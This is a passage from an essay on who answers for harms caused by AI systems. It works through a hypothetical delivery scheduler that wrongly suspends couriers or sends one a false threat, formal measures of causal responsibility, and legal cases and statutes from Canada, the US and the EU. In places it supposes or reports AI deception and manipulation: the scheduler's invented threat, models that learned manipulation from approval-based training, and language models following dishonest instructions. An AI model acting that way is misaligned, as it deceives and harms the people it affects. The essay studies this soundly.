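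Sparrow replies by comparing a system's makers to the parents of grown children, as List also does. But parents ought to let their children leave home, and a company has no comparable duty to let a scheduler write to couriers unsupervised. If the company could have foreseen something like the threat and took an unreasonable risk, it is to blame for taking that risk.

If the company couldn't have foreseen this kind of threat, the threat looks more like an ordinary accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Someone who denies that there is a responsibility gap can ask why a careful company's learning software should be treated differently.

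Sparrow's partial answer is that accidents are exceptions. Using a weapon is wrong from the start if we typically can't hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. But a company that can predict how many false threats its scheduler will send knows enough to be blameworthy if it doesn't act, so the more regular the harm, the less likely it is that no one can be blamed.

Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp recast the problem as one of control. This seems right about what the courier has most reason to want, since he would rather have a scheduler that someone can restrain than a person to blame for one that nobody could. It also gives companies specific things to do, such as testing the scheduler on understaffed Fridays, limiting what it can send and making sure someone can switch it off. *The Start Button Problem* warns that keeping control of a machine's operations can mean losing some of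 the benefits of automating them. For example, a company that has to read every message saves little by having the scheduler write them. Even the best controls won't prevent all harm, and people will still ask who is responsible for the harm that occurs.

### Making someone responsible

List proposes making some AI systems answerable, as companies are, and so rejects the premise that the machine can't be responsible. A company can answer for what it does because it has money to pay compensation, staff who can explain its decisions, and a reputation to lose. A scheduler has none of these unless someone provides them. If the delivery company gave its scheduler money to compensate the courier, the courier would still be getting the company's money, and the company would have a convenient way to shift responsibility for its own decisions onto the scheduler. The proposal makes more sense for a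 system that runs its own business and owns assets that its creators can't reach.

Maximilian Kiener and Trystan Goetze instead propose that people take on responsibility even when they are not at fault. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could do this in advance by agreeing to answer for an artificial agent's actions in exchange for a prestigious office, even if nothing but the agreement connects them to those actions. This reduces Sparrow's worry about treating commanders unfairly, because the officer would know the terms and could refuse the post.

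An agreement can create some kinds of responsibility but not others. A director who agrees to answer for the scheduler can take on duties to explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and restore couriers' accounts, but she can't make herself deserve punishment for a threat she didn't know about and couldn't have prevented. Likewise, if an innocent person volunteers to go to prison in a murderer's place, a court that agrees still punishes someone who doesn't deserve it.

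This also weakens Sparrow's appeal to respect. He thinks we owe a dead soldier's relatives a person who accepts responsibility and can give reasons, and a director who agreed to accept responsibility might be able to do both. In version 2, giving reasons is the harder of the two. A director can say that the company tested its software, but if nobody has discovered the lost-signal criterion, she can't tell the courier why the software suspended him. If a company uses a system whose particular decisions it can't explain, it has created a gap in answerability, even if nobody deserves punishment.

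### Whether someone has to be to blame

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against the demand for someone to blame. It classes retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning roughly that they present some acts as right or wrong regardless of their consequences, and uses a debunking argument against such intuitions. Such an argument tries to show that we would hold a belief whether or not it was true. For example, people might want to punish wrongdoers because groups that punished cheats did better, not because wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If retributive blame is never justified, people who can't find a target for it have lost nothing they were entitled to. They may still be angry, though, so Danaher's prediction about how people will behave could be true even if retributivism is false.

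Groups of people also produce outcomes for which no individual is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses voting procedures like the one in which three managers suspend a courier although each of them thinks the courier shouldn't be suspended. It reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure of this kind with no responsibility gap and no fragmentation of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. We usually accept the gaps in committees because we don't want dictators. So a gap alone isn't enough to condemn an AI system, though this doesn't make every such gap acceptable.

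Some apparent gaps in responsibility are only failures to find out who is to blame. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes how researchers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users can each point to someone else, or to the complexity of the model, when a chatbot gives harmful advice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. But a designer who ignored a clear warning is to blame even if nobody can prove it. Better records might help identify that designer, but they wouldn't help if everyone had been careful.

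### Measuring causal responsibility

Companies often add human reviewers to an automated decision so that someone is responsible for it. Sparrow points out that this may not be enough. A pilot who decides to fire still depends on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and if the computer is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible for the result.

Suppose the delivery company suspends a courier when at least two of a model, a reviewer and a supervisor flag him, and one day all three do. He would still have been suspended if any one of them hadn't flagged him, because the other two flags would have been enough. On the simplest account of causation, something is a cause only if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, so none of the flags caused the suspension.

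Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking how far each choice was from making the difference. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. If the choice wasn't a cause at all, the score is 0. In an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes was decisive and scores 1.

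The same calculation works for the flags. When all three parties flag the courier, the model's flag becomes decisive only if one other flag is removed, so k is 1 and the model scores 1/2. The reviewer and the supervisor also score 1/2. If the supervisor doesn't flag him, the model's flag and the reviewer's are both decisive, so k is 0 and the model and the reviewer each score 1. The table adds a case in which the reviewer copies the model.

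| What happened | Model | Reviewer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flagged the courier independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the model and the reviewer flagged him | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three flagged him, but the reviewer copied the model | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the model's flag is decisive without any other change. If the model hadn't flagged the courier, the reviewer wouldn't have either, leaving only the supervisor's flag. The reviewer still scores 1/2, because his flag becomes decisive if the supervisor's is removed.

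These scores can't be shares of blame. They don't add up to 1, even though each row describes a single suspension. They also ignore what the parties are like and why they acted. When the model and the reviewer act independently, they get the same score, although the model may not be a moral agent. A faulty sensor that raised the same flag would get that score too. A reviewer who flags the courier out of spite scores the same as one who makes an honest mistake. If a lazy reviewer copies the model instead of checking its output, his own score stays the same and the model's rises from 1/2 to 1. If the scores measured blame, the model would get more blame because he didn't do his job.

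A company could also lower everyone's score by adding people, even if nobody is more careful than before. If nine parties flag the courier and five flags are enough, four flags would have to be removed before any remaining one is decisive, so each party scores 1/5. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low scores as a sign that a machine can survive the failure of a component. That is useful in a machine, but people who know their own decision probably won't matter may take less care over it.

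Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure of causal responsibility. They separately define a person's "degree of blame" as the causal responsibility score the person should have expected before acting, given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullet scores 1 for causal responsibility and the others score 0. Each man has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the live bullet.

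Suppose the reviewer knows that the model has flagged the courier, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance the supervisor will too. His degree of blame for adding a flag is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55. If he thinks the chance is only 50 per cent, it is 0.75. So his degree of blame is lower if he expects the supervisor to approve almost anything, though that expectation does little to excuse flagging a courier who did nothing wrong. The measure now takes account of what people believed, but it still ignores whether they acted wrongly.

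Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for how normal each event is, because this affects people's judgements about causes. If the model flags half of all couriers every week but the supervisor rarely flags anyone, people may say the supervisor caused the suspension, even when the two flags have the same score.

### How people assign blame

Experiments show that people blame AI systems. In Carro and Lagnado's story about bank hacking, the AI got more blame than the user when the user had set only a goal. Participants rated the AI and the user out of 100 each, and the two averages added up to more than 120 in every version, so participants weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

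By contrast, observers in the experiment by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues didn't treat the use of a machine as an excuse for the principal. The difference may arise because these observers could see that the principal had asked for something unethical, whereas many of Carro and Lagnado's participants read about a user who hadn't.

In the study about a legal decision, as the AI's involvement grew, it gained more responsibility than the human lost, while in the bank story the user's blame fell by more than the AI's rose. So people don't seem to transfer blame from humans to machines at a fixed rate.

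Danaher cites older research that helps explain why people blame machines. People readily see agency behind events, especially when something moves in a way that ordinary physical forces don't seem to explain. They also punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so harms their own interests. Studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggest that people choose punishments mainly by how bad the act was and how blameworthy the offender is, and less by what would deter others.

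These findings support Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone or something to blame, but they don't show that an AI system deserves blame. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs were guilty. Small changes in wording can also greatly change people's judgments. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, the user's average causal rating roughly halved. If the user contributed the same amount in both stories, at least one of those averages is inaccurate.

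A follower of Strawson might give surveys more weight. On one reading of his view, which Watson describes, to be responsible is just to be treated as responsible within our practices. If most people came to resent AI systems and demand better from them, AI systems might become responsible. Fischer and Ravizza object that this could put a community's practices beyond criticism, however bad they were. On R. Jay Wallace's more moderate view, facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but those practices commit us to fairness. Surveys can then help to show whom people hold responsible, but we would still have to ask whether it is fair to demand regard from something that may not understand the demand.

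## How law decides whose act it was

A court that hears the courier's case has to decide whether somebody must compensate him or reopen his account, even if philosophers leave open who is to blame for the suspension. In recent cases and statutes, courts and legislators in Canada, the United States and the European Union have looked for a person or company to hold liable, but they differ over which one and over whether a human has to make the decision.

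### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy didn't cover completed trips. A page the chatbot had linked to stated the policy correctly.

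In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for information its chatbot gave (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers, who decided the claim, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

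The airline's defence would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a separate agent, because employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

Rivers considered separately whose statement it was and whether anyone was at fault. The statement was Air Canada's because it appeared on Air Canada's website. But the airline had to pay because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. On this reasoning, the false warning in version 3 would be the delivery company's statement, since it went out through the company's messaging tool under its name. The company might still not be liable for negligence if it had tested its scheduler carefully.

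The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and neither side had a lawyer. The airline never explained what sort of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may have been giving prewritten answers. Sookman (2024), a commentary on the case, calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### Vendors that screen job applicants

Moffatt had only one company to sue, but when an employer buys software to screen applicants, two companies are involved. The employer can say that the software made the decision, and the vendor can say that the employer did.

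Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12.55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

The federal laws Mobley relied on forbid employers to discriminate and define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, held that this definition could cover Workday if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. The agent here is Workday, not its software. An agent in this legal sense is a party that carries out functions for someone else, and nobody has to show that the software has beliefs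 or goals.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin tested this argument with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. So if vendors weren't liable as agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for this deliberate racial discrimination.

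The supplier in version 2 is in almost the same position as this vendor, because it hid what it knew from the company. But the courier would have a harder case under these laws, because he would have to show that penalising lost signal disadvantaged a group the laws protect, such as people of a particular race.

Lin didn't think every software vendor is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The rating rule in version 1 is similar to the spreadsheet. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does more than apply the employer's criteria, since it recommends some applicants and rejects others. The software he described is closer to version 2.

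On this test, a vendor becomes more likely to be liable as its software does more of the deciding. Hart and Honoré's rule about free and deliberate intervention seemed to imply the opposite, that more capable software would provide a better excuse. The results differ because Lin asked what function the employer had delegated, not who or what carried it out. She thought that treating software differently from people could "gut" the laws against discrimination. Under such a distinction, a firm that would be liable for calculating lower pensions for women could escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. The vendor's liability doesn't replace the employer's, because an employer can't avoid its duties by delegating them.

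Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday because Mobley hadn't alleged that it meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. She let him continue with claims of "disparate impact", which don't require intent. For these, a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity against a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. A plaintiff can do all of this even if nobody chose the criterion that produced the disparity.

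### The Workday case since 2024

Lin had to assume at the stage of her 2024 ruling that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what Workday's software does. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Her order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that a second tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends those applicants less often.

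According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Workday objected that it doesn't offer employment recommendations. Whether that is right depends partly on how employers use the labels. A "low" label is only information if a recruiter still reads the application, but it is close to a rejection if nobody reads applications labeled "low".

In June 2026 Lin ruled that the applicants could also use California's discrimination law, even for people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. Her reason was that Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters, CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports. According to HR Dive, Workday hadn't challenged the assertion that it designed, maintained and controlled the tools there. Under state law, then, a rejection by an employer in Texas can be partly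 Workday's act in California. Lin also allowed a claim that the software picks out ill and disabled people by indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claim, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

The applicants asked in September to sue as a class. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, explain that the applicants are challenging the technology, which they say applies common screening logic across employers, rather than individual recruiters' decisions. This resembles the case of the ten warehouses that share a model, except that here the applicants are trying to hold the vendor liable.

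Workday replied on 10 November 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

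That comparison would count against the applicants if it showed that the features didn't affect who was rejected. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a tool could change many people's chances without changing what a typical applicant reports. A better comparison would be between similar applicants for similar jobs, with and without the features.

Workday also asked Lin to break up the group pursuing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported on 12 November that she hadn't yet decided. According to Bot Mutiny, the hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, or that it was in fact any employer's agent.

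### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an argument much like Workday's. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in outline. It also said that it merely sent information to its clients, who made the decisions.

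European data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards. These normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

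In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman refused a loan couldn't use her right to an explanation against SCHUFA, the credit agency that had the information. The bank couldn't explain the calculation either, because it had never seen it.

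Lin made a similar argument about the gap that would open if vendors weren't liable. But Lin asked whether an employer had delegated part of its traditional job, while the Court of Justice asked how much the recipient relied on the result. Under the Court's test, SCHUFA could produce two scores in the same way and have made a decision in only one case, because one bank follows its scores and another treats them as one fact among many. This is an odd way to identify an act, since it depends on what somebody else does afterwards, but it is a more sensible way to decide who owes an explanation.

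The ruling remains the leading European authority on such scores. In February 2025 the same court decided a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that people in her position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This right helps with answerability, but it doesn't mean anyone is to blame for a poor score.

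### Decisions that a human has to make

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, requiring a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It covers self-employed couriers as well as employees. The automatic suspensions in versions 1 and 2 would be unlawful, even if the reasons for them were good.

A company might respond by having a manager approve whatever the software proposes. A manager who approves 200 suspensions an hour has 18 seconds for each. The rule doesn't specify how much thought a human decision requires, but two other parts of the directive make rubber-stamping harder. People who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the company can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The company must also give the worker written reasons by the day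 the suspension takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

In version 2, the duty to give reasons might help more than the manager's signature. A manager who has to write down why the courier can't work has to find out why the software flagged the courier, because "the system flagged you" is hardly a reason. The company may then discover the lost-signal criterion, and if it can't find a reason, it shouldn't suspend him.

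The ban on automated suspensions doesn't cover the threat in version 3, because the scheduler never closes an account. A more relevant provision bars companies from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers, but it protects only people with an employment relationship, so a self-employed courier couldn't rely on it.

A courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company until the member state has written it into national law, although the European Commission can take a state that missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to court. What he can demand from the company therefore depends on where he works and how that country has worded its law.

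In Umair Ayyub's case, which this law doesn't cover, Uber Eats's reviewers could consider only five matters. A European platform that limited its reviewers in this way could argue that a human had made the decision. A court would then have to determine whether someone who may not consider the worker's main argument is really deciding anything. The worker's lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court of Justice looked beyond the bank's formal decision to what had determined it in practice.

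### Autonomy as a defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's defence, as Rivers understood it, is the sort of argument this statute rules out.

The statute doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. Defendants can still present evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. If the delivery company were sued in California over the threat in version 3, it couldn't argue that the scheduler had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted a threat, and it might win.

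AB 316 therefore stops a company from arguing that its scheduler was an agent that chose for itself, but leaves the court to examine a claim that the scheduler was a tool that malfunctioned. This division seems sensible, because a court can look into what the company knew and tested, while a trial about whether the scheduler acted autonomously might never end. Even if philosophers agreed that the scheduler had intended the threat, the company could not use this as a defence.

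### Manipulation by objective or effect

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. A company may not sell or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if three further things are true:

- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
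- they lead someone to take a decision that he wouldn't otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to distort people's behaviour. But "purposefully" seems to require intention, since a technique can hardly have a purpose unless someone or something has given it one. The Act's preamble partly answers this by stating that the companies need not have intended to cause significant harm. It adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the companies couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

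In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system can use manipulative techniques its makers never intended, for instance because it learned them in training. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users' approval would be an example. This reading is close to accounts of manipulation based on a system's function rather than anyone's intention. It still doesn't treat the system as the wrongdoer, because the Act prohibits selling or using such a system, and only people and companies do that.

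The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban. The false warning in version 3 is deceptive and changes what the courier does, but one lost Friday evening probably isn't significant harm. A companion app that uses a parting hook to keep a user for another minute would probably fall outside the ban too, unless years of such hooks did serious damage. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

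### Whom each rule reaches

| Case or law | Who answers | Must a human decide? | Must anyone intend the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | The company whose website it is | No | No, carelessness is enough |
| Workday's screening tools | Possibly the vendor, as well as the employers | No | Not for disparate impact |
| SCHUFA's credit scores | The agency, if lenders rely heavily on its score | Normally, if the person asks | No |
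| Platform Work Directive | The platform | Yes, for suspensions and similar decisions | No |
| AB 316 | Whoever another law makes liable | No | Depends on the other law |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | The company that sells or uses the system | No | No, an effect is enough |

Rules about effects are most useful when nobody knows what the software is doing. A careful vendor can be liable for a disparity it never noticed, so it has a reason to check for one. But a worker has to find the disparity before he can complain about it, which usually takes data on many other people. A rule that requires a human decision helps an individual courier on the day he is suspended, provided the human can do more than approve the software's decision.

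None of the six makes the AI system itself legally responsible. In the careful variant of version 2, a court could order a company to reinstate the courier under the directive's rules even though nobody had been negligent. The threat in version 3 fits these rules less easily, because they mostly concern decisions about people, false statements that cost them money, or serious harm. A courier who rode for one evening because of a lie and received his normal pay might have a good moral complaint but very little to sue for.

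### Legal duties and personhood for AI systems

Some lawmakers have considered making the system itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The aim was to ensure victims could recover money when no human was clearly at fault. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

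The main objection to personhood is that principals could use it to shield themselves from liability, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn in *Of, for, and by the people*. Suppose the delivery company registers its scheduler as a legal person and gives it 10,000 euros. The scheduler then wrongly costs 100 couriers 500 euros each, or 50,000 euros in total. If the couriers can sue only the scheduler, they recover a fifth of their losses, while the company keeps the money it made from the shifts.

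Defenders of personhood can point out that ordinary companies already allow this. Shareholders usually lose only what they have invested, and legislators respond by requiring insurance in dangerous trades or letting courts hold the owners of a sham company liable. They could do the same for artificial persons. This is a fair reply, but each remedy depends on finding a human or a company with money. The reply also suggests that the damage comes less from making the scheduler liable than from letting its liability replace the company's. Lin's ruling shows that the law can add a defendant without releasing the first one.

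List's proposal to make some AI systems answerable has a similar weakness. Even if a system ran its own business, its creators could move the profits elsewhere before the couriers brought their claims.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, and that the law could impose duties on the agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights or property. They worry about AI "henchmen", which would break the law for their principals without the fear of prison that holds back a human employee. The experiments on delegated cheating make this worry reasonable, since language models carried out many more dishonest instructions than people did.

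Such a duty would give a court a standard for judging the scheduler's conduct. If a human dispatcher may not lie to frighten a courier into working, a court could apply the same rule to the scheduler and make the company pay when the scheduler breaks it. This resembles Laitinen and Sahlgren's idea that a machine ought to function as if it had a moral agent's duties. A sceptic can accept this arrangement and still deny that the scheduler literally has any duty, because in practice the burden falls on whoever built or deployed it.

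### Why a ruling doesn't settle moral agency

A court can treat something as a legal party without believing it can be blamed. Under maritime law, people can sue a ship and have it sold to pay their claims, though nobody thinks the ship did wrong. Personhood for AI systems could similarly be a way to get victims paid. If a legislature made the scheduler an electronic person, its parameters would stay the same, and so would its ability, if any, to understand why threatening people is wrong.

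It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that something lacks moral status because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Rivers described a chatbot as part of a website in order to decide who owed Moffatt money. He heard no evidence about whether it had beliefs or goals, and he didn't need any. Slavery is a much graver example. American slave states denied that enslaved people were persons and treated them as property, yet tried and punished them for crimes as responsible adults.

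Legal liability often has little to do with blame. A legislature may make a company liable without fault because the company can insure against the loss, or because it is best placed to prevent the next one. These are good reasons to make the delivery company compensate the courier when its software wrongly suspends him, and they would still apply if every engineer had been careful or if the software turned out to be a moral agent.
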